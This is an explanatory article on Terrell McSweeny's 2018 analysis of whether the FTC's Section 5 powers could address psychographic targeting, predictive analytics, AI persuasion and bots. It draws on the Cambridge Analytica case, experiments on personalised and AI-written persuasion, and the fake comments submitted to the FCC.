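# Terrell McSweeny on whether the FTC is keeping pace with psychographics, predictive analytics, AI and bots

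## The FTC's powers and McSweeny's views before 2018

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Woodrow Wilson's administration founded it in 1914, mainly to counter trusts and monopolies. It has since become the main federal enforcer on consumer privacy and data security, largely by applying one broadly worded law to each new kind of business. In July 2018, three months after leaving the agency, Terrell McSweeny published an article in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* on whether the FTC was keeping pace with psychographics, predictive analytics, artificial intelligence and bots. Psychographics means choosing messages for people according to their inferred personality, attitudes or emotions. Predictive analytics uses data about past behaviour to estimate what a person is like or will do. Bots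 are software that acts automatically online, often through accounts that pass for real people.

McSweeny, a lawyer and a Democrat, was an FTC commissioner from April 2014 to April 2018. The Senate confirmed her by 95 votes to 1, according to the FTC (2014). Her FTC biography shows that she was previously chief counsel for competition policy in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and, from 2009 to 2012, a domestic policy adviser in the Obama White House.

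### What Section 5 forbids

The broadly worded law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair methods of competition" and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The original 1914 act contained only the first phrase. Congress added the second, which protects consumers directly, in 1938. Congress left the terms undefined on purpose, which is largely why a 1914 statute can cover mobile apps. The FTC (1980) explained in a letter to two senators that any complete list of unfair practices would soon have gone out of date or left loopholes.

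The FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception in a policy statement, over the dissent of two commissioners. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, though the agency need not show that it misled anyone. Fine print will not necessarily correct a misleading headline. Second, the FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would respond. A bakery may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, because only a few people would think the name meant it came from Denmark. If a seller aims a message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond, so it allows for terminally ill people's special susceptibility to exaggerated cures and for doctors' expertise when they read a drug advertisement. Third, the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses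 or does. The FTC presumes that express claims are material.

The case against Turn, a digital advertising company, applied this test to online tracking. According to McSweeny's *Consumer Protection in the Age of Connected Everything* (2018), the FTC alleged that Turn's privacy policy told people they could prevent targeted advertising by blocking or limiting cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a browser, but that the company kept tracking people who did so. Turn settled, but such cases depend on a broken promise, and a company that tracks people without promising anything is much harder to pursue this way. In a discussion at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, McSweeny acknowledged that US law had no universal requirement to have a privacy policy (transcript in Brookings Institution, *Is Information Market Power?*, 2016).

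Unfairness does not depend on a promise. The FTC may call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Congress wrote these conditions into the statute in 1994. They are strict because the FTC had alarmed Congress in the 1970s by using its unfairness power against what the agency saw as breaches of public policy. An FTC official later called this a misuse of the power. Public policy may now count as evidence of unfairness but cannot be the primary basis for finding it.

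The 1980 letter remains the fullest explanation of what the conditions mean. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small harm to many people can qualify, but speculative harm does not, and emotional harm ordinarily does not. In weighing benefits, the FTC also counts the burdens a remedy would place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. The agency relies first on consumers to avoid harm by comparing products and rejecting the bad ones, and it steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. One example in the letter is a firm that took home furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owner bought parts or services. Another is the promotion of fake cures to cancer patients, which the FTC treated as undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. But the FTC conceded that undue influence in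 advertising is hard to define, and it limited itself to practices close to coercion that cause significant injury.

The third ban, on unfair methods of competition, protects the competitive process. It covers violations of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits cartels and monopolisation, and the Clayton Act of 1914, which governs mergers among other things. It also covers some conduct that neither act prohibits. Under the principles that applied for most of McSweeny's term, the FTC was to consider consumer welfare when challenging such conduct and to use the "rule of reason", under which courts in other antitrust cases weigh good and bad economic effects (FTC, 2015).

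### The limits on those powers

Section 5 is broadly worded, but its remedies are weak. When the FTC proves a first violation and the company has broken no specific rule, "all we can do is order them to stop", as Slaughter (2021) put it in *Keynote Remarks of FTC Acting Chairwoman Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*. The remedies were a little stronger in McSweeny's years, because the agency could still go straight to federal court to recover ill-gotten gains or repay consumers. The Supreme Court ended that option in April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*.

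Civil penalties, meaning fines paid to the government, generally apply only to a second offence. A company that settles signs a consent order, usually without admitting liability, and then owes a penalty for each violation of the order. The U.S. Code sets the penalty at $10,000, which the FTC raises every year for inflation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. The FTC has one way to extend a case to other firms. According to the FTC (2025), once it has won a litigated administrative case, it can seek penalties from anyone else who knowingly does the same thing. The statute excludes consent orders from this provision, so the settlement with Turn exposed only Turn to future penalties.

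A rule would solve much of this, since a company that knowingly breaks one can owe penalties the first time. Most federal agencies write rules by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final version. For unfair or deceptive practices in general, the FTC must use a longer procedure that the Magnuson-Moss Act created in 1975. Slaughter went through the steps:

1. The FTC publishes an advance notice, takes public comments and informs Congress.
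2. It proposes a specific rule, which requires reason to believe that the practice is prevalent, and informs Congress again.
3. After a second round of comments, anyone who wants to speak can request a hearing before an independent officer. If important facts are in dispute, the officer may let the parties cross-examine each other.
4. The officer makes findings and recommendations, on which the public can comment too.
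5. The commissioners decide on the final rule.

Some of these rules took more than eight years, and by 2021 the agency had not completed a new one since the 1980s. Slaughter thought the procedure's reputation was "quite overblown" and blamed many of the delays on the FTC's own internal rules, which it could change. There was little recent evidence either way, because no one had tried for a generation. Congress has let the FTC use the ordinary, quicker procedure for some subjects, including children's online privacy.

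Section 5 exempts banks, airlines and common carriers such as telephone companies, and the FTC Act generally does not cover non-profits. In *The Challenge of New Technologies at a Time of Transition*, McSweeny (2016) pointed out that some of the largest data breaches had happened at universities and health systems, which are often non-profits and so outside the FTC's authority. The carrier exemption grew more important in 2015, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, classed broadband providers as common carriers. The FCC then wrote privacy rules for them, but Congress repealed those rules in 2017 without giving the FTC authority over the providers. In an interview with Axios that year, *FTC's McSweeny*, she complained that the FTC could not hold internet providers even to the standards it applied to Google and Facebook.

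### Rules, enforcement and understanding the technology

McSweeny started from these limits in her speeches of 2016 and 2017, and repeatedly asked how far the FTC could rely on suing companies after the event and where the country needed rules in advance. At Brookings in February 2016 she called after-the-fact enforcement a good general model, but favoured rules where there was evidence of market failure. She gave the example of the FCC's Open Internet Order, which barred broadband providers from blocking or slowing content. By December 2016 she was arguing for a mixture of cooperation between agencies, narrow regulation in key areas, and enforcement that treats technologies neutrally but rests on technical knowledge. She wanted "more than one cop on the beat", with scientists at the drug regulator and engineers at the road-safety agency contributing expertise the FTC lacked.

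McSweeny's doubts about enforcement had grown by 2017, when the FCC proposed to undo its open-internet rules and leave the policing to the FTC. She told Axios that it can take years to detect, investigate and prosecute a harmful practice. A new video service that cannot reach its customers because it cannot pay the network's owner may fail before a case ends, and no remedy would revive it. This argument is strong when the harm is to a young company's growth, but weaker for an ordinary false claim, which an order can stop and a refund can partly repair.

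On 19 October 2016, McSweeny spoke at ITIF's *Data Innovation Day 2016*, a Washington conference on algorithms and automation. According to Nextgov's *Why regulators need to grok new tech*, she said one of the biggest mistakes policymakers could make was failing to understand what they were trying to regulate. She said artificial intelligence, machine learning and connected devices had things in common but might need "slightly different policy responses". She also cited the FTC's hiring of computer scientists and its in-house research on drones, ransomware and smart televisions.

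Her examples at Brookings show why she thought this expertise mattered. Researchers had found an office-supplies chain that charged different prices for staplers depending on how far the shopper was from a store. They had also found women who were not seeing advertisements for career coaching. McSweeny said almost anyone, including the company responsible, would call the second result a problem, but it was very hard to work out how it had happened. She said an algorithm could look harmless and still disadvantage a group of people. She asked whether existing laws on credit, housing and civil rights gave enough protection against automated discrimination, and whether anyone could tell when it was happening. She did not rule out enforcement cases but expected them to depend heavily on their facts.

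In the meantime, she wanted companies to practice "data ethics by design", which meant testing their own systems, tracking the results and responding when something went wrong. A year later, in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Connected Everything*, McSweeny (2017) listed six basic requirements: transparency, choice, explainability, testing, data quality and remediation. The law-review version added compliance. She offered the list as the start of a conversation with industry, and it had no legal force.

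### Connected devices

That February 2017 speech, at New York Law School, was about how a century-old agency protects people whose toothbrushes and thermostats are online. McSweeny argued in part that the FTC had already applied Section 5 to shops, then websites, then apps, and could extend it to connected devices. In the three security cases she named, the FTC accused two makers of home routers, ASUS and D-Link, of inadequate security, and accused TRENDnet of misrepresenting the security of its video cameras. The alleged failures in these and similar cases were basic, such as passwords built into the product, login details stored in readable text and untested software. In a privacy case, the agency alleged that InMobi, a mobile advertising network, had tracked people's locations after they refused permission.

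The harder part was that buyers could not see the risks. In an October 2016 speech, *Keynote Remarks of Commissioner Terrell McSweeny*, McSweeny (2016) contrasted a fitness tracker with a connected toaster. An employee offered cheaper health insurance for wearing the tracker can find out what it collects and decide whether the discount is worth it. The toaster's owner plugs it in and forgets it, and may not care if a hacker learns how she toasts her bagels. But hackers can also use the toaster to get into her home network or to attack strangers. They had just assembled insecure cameras and video recorders into what she called "bot armies", which flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with a reported 620 gigabits of junk data per second.

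Such attacks fit poorly under a law built around consumer choice. The owner of a hijacked router may notice nothing worse than a slow connection, so she has little reason to pay for a safer router, and the victim of the attack never bought the device. McSweeny did not describe the problem in terms of the unfairness test, but it helps explain why she repeatedly asked Congress in her speeches for comprehensive data-security legislation.

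Product lifetimes raised a similar difficulty. A person who buys a thermostat expects it to last ten years, but the maker of a connected one can stop supporting it at any time. When Nest abruptly shut down its Revolv smart-home hub in 2016, the FTC looked at how many units the company had sold, whether it had offered full refunds and how it had told customers. McSweeny wanted manufacturers either to state clearly at the start how long they would support a product or to meet reasonable expectations.

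She presented all this as good for business too, citing a government survey of more than 41,000 households in which 84 percent expressed concern about online privacy and security and one in five reported a breach. The survey is clearer evidence of worry than of lost sales, and McSweeny said only that distrust "may be affecting" the adoption of connected devices.

### Data and market power

The Brookings discussion was about whether holding a great deal of data gives a company market power. McSweeny would not rule it out, but she said that data came from many sources and was fairly easy to collect, and that data-driven markets had so far shown low barriers to entry, with newcomers overtaking established companies. A legally acquired monopoly is lawful in the United States. McSweeny was concerned about a company using its position to extend a monopoly into another market or to shut out new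 rivals, the kind of conduct at issue in the earlier Microsoft case. When an audience member asked what these companies' business model was if information was not market power, she replied that she had not meant to deny that vast amounts of data could bring an advantage, or even market power, and that the question needed more study.

She was more willing to press the agencies on harms other than higher prices. Antitrust enforcers like numbers, and damage to quality or innovation is hard to measure, but she thought they should pursue it anyway. The merger cases she cited had a mixed record:

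- Innovation was a prominent issue in Verisk's proposed purchase of EagleView, a supplier of aerial images of property.
- The FTC examined the same kind of harm when the property-listing sites Zillow and Trulia merged, found no effect on prices and took no action.
- It challenged the merger of Steris and Synergy, two sterilisation companies, on a theory of lost innovation, and lost in court.
- The Justice Department won its case against Bazaarvoice, which sold software for online product reviews.

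The merger of Zillow and Trulia left open a question that McSweeny called a frontier, which was how an enforcer should respond when a merger harms quality but doesn't change prices, especially where a service has two sets of customers, such as users and advertisers. Privacy is part of this question because companies can compete on it as they do on other aspects of quality. She still wanted to keep antitrust separate from consumer protection, and thought it "very tricky" to use competition law against privacy harms as such.

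By 2017 McSweeny was more explicit about her concern over concentration, though she told Axios that she still avoided generalising about data. That year she published "FTC 2.0: Keeping Pace with Online Platforms", an article on the largest internet companies, in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (volume 32, issue 3).

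## The risks described in the 2018 article

McSweeny's article appeared in July 2018, during a scandal over Facebook data that regulators in Britain and the United States were still investigating. In March, journalists had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had bought the personal data of 50 million Facebook users, a figure that later rose to 87 million. *Does Data Privacy Need its Own Agency* recounts that Congress held hearings but passed none of the privacy bills its members introduced.

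McSweeny (2018), in *Psychographics, Predictive Analytics, Artificial Intelligence, & Bots*, opened with the public outrage at these reports, which she treated as allegations. She thought the outrage suggested that many data-driven platforms made money in ways their users did not expect. She then listed risks that had emerged over the previous year. People were using technology to manipulate perceptions and emotion, spread false news quickly, and make deepfakes, which are fake video and audio in which one person's face replaces another's. Others were using it against democratic processes, through propaganda on social networks and millions of fake comments to the FCC while it was revising its Open Internet rules.

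McSweeny suggested that regulators, policymakers, consumers and "even the platforms themselves" might be significantly underestimating these risks. The Cambridge Analytica reports alleged that a company took people's data without their knowledge and that it used the data to manipulate voters. Investigators have since found strong evidence for the first allegation and very little for the second.

### From a personality quiz to a list of voters

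Psychographic targeting relies on people's online behaviour and personal data to guess traits they have not disclosed. Cambridge Analytica took its method from research at the University of Cambridge, where psychologists had predicted people's personalities from the public Facebook pages they "liked". The psychologists scored people on five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Liking the pages for *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days*, George W. Bush and hip-hop, for example, could point to a conservative and conventional personality. The researchers argued that their algorithm might judge someone's personality better than the person's friends or spouse could.

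The FTC's 2019 complaint, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, describes how the company turned this research into a product. Cambridge Analytica never answered it, so the FTC later treated the allegations as undisputed.

In June 2014 the company's British parent, SCL Elections, signed a contract with a firm owned by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge. Kogan was valuable because he already had a Facebook app. Facebook then let apps collect data from their users and their users' friends. It had announced in April that it would stop apps from collecting friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year.

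That summer the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans, for a few dollars each, to answer questions and share their Facebook data. Half initially refused to share the data. The app then assured people that it would not download their names "or any other identifiable information". But it collected each person's Facebook user ID, which leads directly to their profile.

Kogan used the survey answers and likes to train an algorithm to find which likes tended to go with which answers. It could then estimate personality from likes alone, so Kogan could also score the friends, who had answered no questions. He generally wanted at least ten likes before trusting a score.

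Kogan and Cambridge Analytica matched the personality profiles to voter records so that a campaign could find the people described. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), explained in a letter to Parliament closing its investigation that they matched people by name, date of birth and location. Cambridge Analytica then used further models to predict each voter's partisanship and interests, and grouped similar voters so that a campaign could aim advertisements at each group.

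According to the FTC, 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, which collected data about 50 to 65 million of their friends. The figure of 87 million is Facebook's upper estimate for the whole world. In Britain, by Facebook's counts, fewer than 1,800 people used the app, but it collected data about at least a million. Almost no one affected had seen the quiz, so they had no chance to refuse it.

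Facebook's conduct supports McSweeny's suggestion that platforms underestimated the risk. In May 2014 Kogan asked to keep the wider access after the year ended. Facebook refused because this would break its terms, but it let the app keep running for the rest of the year. After press reports in December 2015, Facebook told Kogan and the companies to delete the data, and accepted their signed assurances that they had. SCL's chief executive, Alexander Nix, did not sign a certificate until April 2017, and staff were still deleting linked databases and backups around that time. The ICO later found data that appeared to come from the project in personal Gmail accounts and on servers. According to the FTC, other people or organisations still had the data, or models built from it, in 2019.

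### What Cambridge Analytica could do with the data

Nix had promoted the company as able to swing voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. But the ICO reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and found that SCL mostly used free, widely available software and standard prediction methods. SCL claimed in its marketing to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. Most of what it held was commercial data that any campaign could buy. A list from September 2015 included about 500 facts from consumer-data companies on each of 160 million people, but only ten psychographic measures on each of 30 million.

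The predictions were also less accurate than the publicity implied. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. This matters because at most 270,000 of the roughly 30 million American voters in Kogan's data, fewer than 1 percent, had used the app. Some SCL staff doubted that the method was reliable and worried about their leaders' public statements.

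The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which data or where. It concluded that no one could have used Kogan's data in the Brexit referendum, because the data covered American voters. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, an academic article from 2024, still names the Vote Leave campaign among those in which Cambridge Analytica was involved. The ICO, which had the company's servers, found no involvement beyond early enquiries about the membership data of UKIP, a party that favoured leaving. Vote Leave used AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked closely with SCL, but AggregateIQ relied on data from the campaign and Facebook's standard advertising tools.

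The ICO investigated data handling and did not try to measure whether advertisements changed anyone's vote. Researchers have studied that question separately by testing whether people respond more to messages that match their traits.

### Whether tailored messages persuade people

The best-known test was published in 2017, before the scandal. Matz and colleagues tailored Facebook advertisements to users' predicted personalities and recorded differences in what people bought. The experiments reached more than 3.5 million people and focused on extraversion and openness to experience. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, a 2019 article, calls the result "an impressive hint" of how others could exploit such knowledge, and notes that Matz and colleagues did not claim the method would work on everyone. Purchases are better evidence than opinions about an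 advertisement, but buying a product is a much smaller decision than changing one's vote.

With generative AI, a campaign no longer needs a copywriter for every personality type. The 2024 paper *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports a test of AI-written iPhone advertisements. People rated an advertisement as more effective when it matched their extraversion or openness. For the advertisement aimed at extraverts, a participant one standard deviation higher in extraversion was willing to pay $33 more for the phone. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which could plausibly be due to chance.

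Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that AI-written political advertisements, too, were more persuasive when they fitted the reader's personality, though the effects on individuals were small, according to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025). Telling people about the targeting may not protect them. In the experiments in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (January 2025), political advertisements that matched participants' level of openness remained more persuasive than those that did not, even when the researchers warned participants.

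Much of this evidence comes from asking people how persuasive they find a message, and their answers may not predict what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied an AI system's emotional language and apparent personality. The changes affected participants' trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their decisions to donate.

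*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study to measure changes in opinion, found that personalisation added very little to persuasion. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared most results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

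They tried three ways of personalising the conversation:

- They put the participant's starting opinion, and the reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations labelled with participants' opinions, reasons and nine personal details, such as age and party.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of information, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

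Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Some psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue around a person's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

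This was only an indirect test of psychographics, because the models received opinions and personal details but no personality scores. The participants had also agreed to take part for a fee, whereas a campaign must first get someone's attention, and targeting may help more with that than once a conversation has begun. Even so, the models had each person's opinion on the issue and the reasons for it. That information is arguably more useful than a personality score guessed from likes, but it made little difference.

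Other results are mixed. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information, had an 81.7 percent higher chance than human debaters of increasing a person's agreement. This is the strongest figure in favour of personalisation, but a comparison with humans does not isolate the effect of the personal information. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI-written messages changed attitudes, but personalised ones did only modestly better than a well-written general message.

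*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals that were generic, correctly personalised or personalised to the wrong kind of person. Correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies, and wrongly personalised appeals did worst in both. A campaign that inferred people's traits with a model as inaccurate as the ICO believed SCL's to be could therefore have done better by sending everyone the same message.

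McSweeny wrote of the risks of "data-fueled analytics and automated technology", and these experiments give more reason to worry about the automated technology than about the analytics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. With extra training, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone using these methods to mislead voters would need hardly any personal data about them.

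### The fake comments to the FCC

The fake comments in McSweeny's list were a cruder kind of deception, and investigators could count them. The FCC received more than 22 million comments in 2017 on its plan to repeal the Open Internet rules. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, and Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describe where they came from:

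| Source | Fake comments | Position on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | For repeal |
| A 19-year-old college student in California | More than 7.7 million | Against repeal |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | Against repeal |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and Comcast, paid $4.2 million for its campaign, or about 50 cents for each fake comment. Internal documents showed that it wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign hired six lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketers. They were supposed to offer prizes such as gift cards to people who agreed to comment. Instead they made up the comments and attached names and addresses they already held. One had copied these details from a data breach posted online.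 The campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress.

The student used automated software and invented names, which is closer to what people usually mean by a bot. Much of the deception on the industry's side came from ordinary marketing companies that misused real people's identities. Software that detects automated accounts might not have caught these comments, but asking the named people whether they had commented would have. There were roughly 8.5 million fake comments on one side and 9.3 million on the other, so the totals were useless as a guide to public opinion.

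The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and concluded that they had not broken New York law. But her office said the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and hidden the industry's role. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices. In 2023, three more agreed to pay $615,000 (Insurance Journal, 2023). Some of these companies had also sent more than a million comments and messages to other agencies and officials.

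The attorney general recommended that agencies block unauthorised bulk submissions and hold advocacy groups responsible for comments they file on behalf of others. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argued on Schneier on Security (2021) that investigators had caught this scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI could produce a similar number of comments that looked genuine. Language models can now give each of a million comments its own wording and story, so agencies can no longer rely on repeated text to detect a fake campaign.

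## Whether existing law was enough, and what McSweeny proposed, 2018 to 2019

In her article, McSweeny wrote that the Cambridge Analytica allegations, if true, underscored the limits of the "largely self-regulatory approach" that the United States takes to consumers' data. She placed the FTC at the centre of the debate over whether that approach was adequate. Most American companies write their own privacy policies, and the FTC's main job is to hold them to those policies. Congress has passed privacy laws for particular kinds of data, such as health records, credit reports and children's data, but no general privacy law.

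Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, was blunter at a hearing in September 2018. "It's a mess," he said (FTC, 2018). The rules for a piece of data depend on who holds it, and companies keep moving into one another's industries. Self-regulation also assumes that people read privacy policies, but Solove said less than 1 percent do. He compared the companies to ten professors who each assign 30 pages a night and each think that is reasonable. Even careful readers would struggle to judge the risk, because what a fact reveals about someone depends on what a company later combines it with. Solove said he could not judge it himself, and the Facebook users who liked *How to Lose a Guy in 10 Days* had even less chance of doing so.

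### McSweeny's last weeks at the FTC

McSweeny responded to the Facebook reports in *Statement of Commissioner Terrell McSweeny regarding news reports alleging unauthorized use*. She repeated her call for data-security legislation and asked for a comprehensive privacy law, rights for people over their own data, and more transparency and accountability from data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information. Lipman (2018) reported in *McSweeny Says FTC Needs New Powers To Tackle Privacy* that on 11 April 2018 she called for the FTC to have more resources and the power to impose fines and write rules on privacy.

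She announced her resignation five days later. In *Statement of Commissioner Terrell McSweeny* (2018), she said she hoped future commissioners would expand the agency's "use of cutting-edge research and technological expertise" and protect its independence. She also noted that she and Maureen Ohlhausen, the Republican acting chairman, had cast more than 500 unanimous votes together.

In May, *Standalone FTC tech bureau seen as good idea, but experts spot pitfalls* (Miller, 2018) reported that McSweeny wanted a freestanding Bureau of Technology alongside the existing bureaus for competition, consumer protection and economics. Rebecca Slaughter, a new Democratic commissioner, supported the idea in July because such a bureau could spot problems in both competition and consumer protection, according to the National Law Review's *Is there a "tech" bureau in the FTC's future?* (2018).

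The FTC was short of people. Frank Pallone, a Democratic congressman, said that month that the agency's privacy and data-security division had 45 full-time employees, 35 of them lawyers able to bring cases. More technologists would help the agency find out what a company's software does, but they would not change what the FTC has to prove or what it can order a company to do afterwards.

### Letting people move their data

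Facebook published McSweeny's next proposal in August 2018, in a series of posts on data portability, which is a person's ability to move their data from one service to another. In *How Should Facebook and Other Companies Protect Privacy While Letting People Share*, McSweeny objected that US law required companies only to notify people and get their consent. She preferred laws that gave people more control, such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people see, correct, delete and move their data, and a new California law that gives them fewer rights.

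McSweeny pointed out that a copy of your data is not much use if you can't move it to another service. A machine-readable file in a common format might help someone change services, but a printed archive would not. She praised the Data Transfer Project, in which Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and others were working on a shared way to move data.

Much of a person's data is also about other people, which complicates moving it to a rival service. Some campaigners wanted users to be able to take their "social graph", meaning their network of friends and interactions, with them. McSweeny asked whether the friends should have to consent first, and what should happen if one refused. She did not mention Cambridge Analytica, but Kogan's app had shown what can go wrong when one person's permission releases a friend's data. She tentatively suggested making it easy for users to invite their friends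 to the new service. This protects the friends, but the new service still has to rebuild the network one invitation at a time, which is much of why competing with Facebook is hard.

The FTC was investigating Facebook when the post appeared. McSweeny did not repeat in it her April request for fines and rules.

### Data as a barrier to competition

McSweeny also favoured portability because it could help start-ups. She said more about data and competition in February 2019, when she was a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling. In Competition Policy International's *CPI Talks… With Terrell McSweeny*, she said that the kind of data a company has generally matters more than the amount. Some data soon goes out of date, and several competitors can often use the same data at once. But data that only one company holds can keep new competitors out unless they can find a good substitute.

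Portability lowers this barrier because customers can bring their data with them. An antitrust agency could instead order the established company to share its data with rivals, but McSweeny warned that this could harm the privacy of the people the data describes. She added that commenters at recent FTC hearings generally thought forced sharing might also weaken companies' incentives to invest.

She therefore still wanted antitrust agencies to leave privacy enforcement to others, except where companies competed on privacy. At the September hearing, Ohlhausen gave the example of a merger between two phone makers that both attract customers by protecting their privacy. Antitrust law was much less useful against Cambridge Analytica, which allegedly obtained people's data by deceit and did not need market power to do so.

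Privacy rules can also hurt competition. At the same hearing, Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer-protection bureau from 2001 to 2004, said that Google and Facebook could easily ask their users for consent. A smaller advertising network that works through other companies' websites cannot easily do this, so a strict consent rule might strengthen Google and Facebook even though it was meant to restrain them.

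### An advertisement aimed at anxious people

If antitrust law was unsuited to the problem, the FTC had to rely mainly on Section 5's bans on deception and unfairness. Those bans suit some of the conduct well. For example, the false assurance in Kogan's app was ordinary deception.

Section 5 is harder to apply when nobody lies. Suppose a company that sells $200 home alarms uses browsing data to infer which people are anxious and, late at night, shows them an advertisement about burglary. The alarm works, the crime figures are accurate and the company has never promised not to target people this way. The FTC could argue that hiding the targeting was a misleading omission, but it would have to show that knowing about it mattered to buyers' choices. Otherwise it would need to prove unfairness, starting with a substantial injury.

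Each buyer has spent $200 but owns a working alarm. The FTC would probably have to show that people bought alarms they would not otherwise have wanted. Sales figures alone could not show this, since anxious people may buy more alarms anyway. The right comparison is between people who saw the targeted advertisement and similar people who saw a general one. If 4 in 1,000 of the first group buy an alarm and 3 in 1,000 of the second do, then showing the targeted advertisement to a million people produces 1,000 extra sales worth $200,000. The other 3,000 buyers would have bought an alarm anyway, and no one can tell which buyers are which. The experiments on personalised messages suggest that the real difference is often small.

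The fear itself would not ordinarily count, since it is an emotional harm. Ohlhausen had sorted the harms in the agency's privacy cases into five kinds: broken promises that override a consumer's choice, financial loss, risks to health or safety, unwarranted intrusion, and damage to reputation. Intrusion is the closest fit, but a hidden guess about someone's mood is less obviously an intrusion than her examples, such as the DesignerWare case, in which software could secretly turn on the cameras of rented laptops.

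Even former officials disagreed about what counts as intrusion. Ohlhausen defended the FTC's case against Vizio, which had collected and shared data on what people watched on its televisions. Beales saw "no harm there at all". He would count a subjective harm only if it was "highly offensive to a reasonable person", a test he took from private privacy lawsuits. Solove thought secret uses of data did real damage, because people who feel tricked by one product stop trusting others.

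The second condition is that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. An anxious person can close the advertisement, compare prices or wait until morning. The FTC would reply that the advertisement looked ordinary and she could not know why it had reached her. Bogen, Rieke and Masuga, in *How algorithmic decision tools impact consumer welfare*, told the FTC that this lack of visibility impedes consumer protection, and urged it to encourage platforms to open all advertisements and targeting criteria to public scrutiny. The FTC could also cite the 2025 experiments in which warnings did not remove the advantage of targeted political messages. Still, a person can shop around without knowing why she saw an advertisement, and an accurate alarm advertisement is not much like the fake cancer cures that the FTC treated as undue influence.

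Even if the FTC proved both points, the company could cite the benefits. Some buyers will be glad to have the alarm, and advertising pays for free services. The Niskanen Center (2018), a Washington think tank, emphasized the consumer benefits of AI in digital advertising in comments to the agency. Beales added that advertisers have a strong reason to make their algorithms accurate because they lose business when they misjudge a customer. This is a fair answer to worries about mistakes, but in the alarm example the company profits by identifying anxious people correctly.

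The FTC's case would be much easier if the company had invented the burglaries. It would be even harder if the advertisement promoted a political candidate. Ohlhausen said at the hearing that Section 5 covers only practices in or affecting commerce, a limit that "everyone forgets". Several of the risks on McSweeny's list were political, and although a company that sells voter data is plainly in commerce, a campaign's message to voters may not be.

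Predictions raise another problem when companies use them to turn people away. Solove imagined hotels refusing a guest because an algorithm predicted that he would damage the room. The guest has done nothing wrong, so he has no false record to correct. Ohlhausen suggested learning from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people know when certain data has counted against them in decisions on loans, jobs or insurance, and correct it. That helps if the data is wrong, but less if the data is right and the problem is the prediction. David Vladeck, who directed the consumer bureau from 2009 to 2013, thought Section 5 could cover an algorithm that discriminated by sex, for example, if its designers or users had reason to know, but he expected the FTC's burden of proof to be very high. Beales thought Section 5 should not cover such cases and preferred to leave them to specific laws on equal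 credit.

### Whether Congress should give the FTC more power

On 18 July 2018 all five commissioners appeared before a House subcommittee. Joseph Simons, the new Republican chairman, called Section 5 "an imperfect tool", according to the transcript in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Federal Trade Commission* (2019). He wanted a data-security law that would let the FTC seek civil penalties, cover non-profits and common carriers, and write rules by the quicker procedure. His requests were narrower than McSweeny's, because a law on protecting stored data from theft would do nothing about the alarm advertisement.

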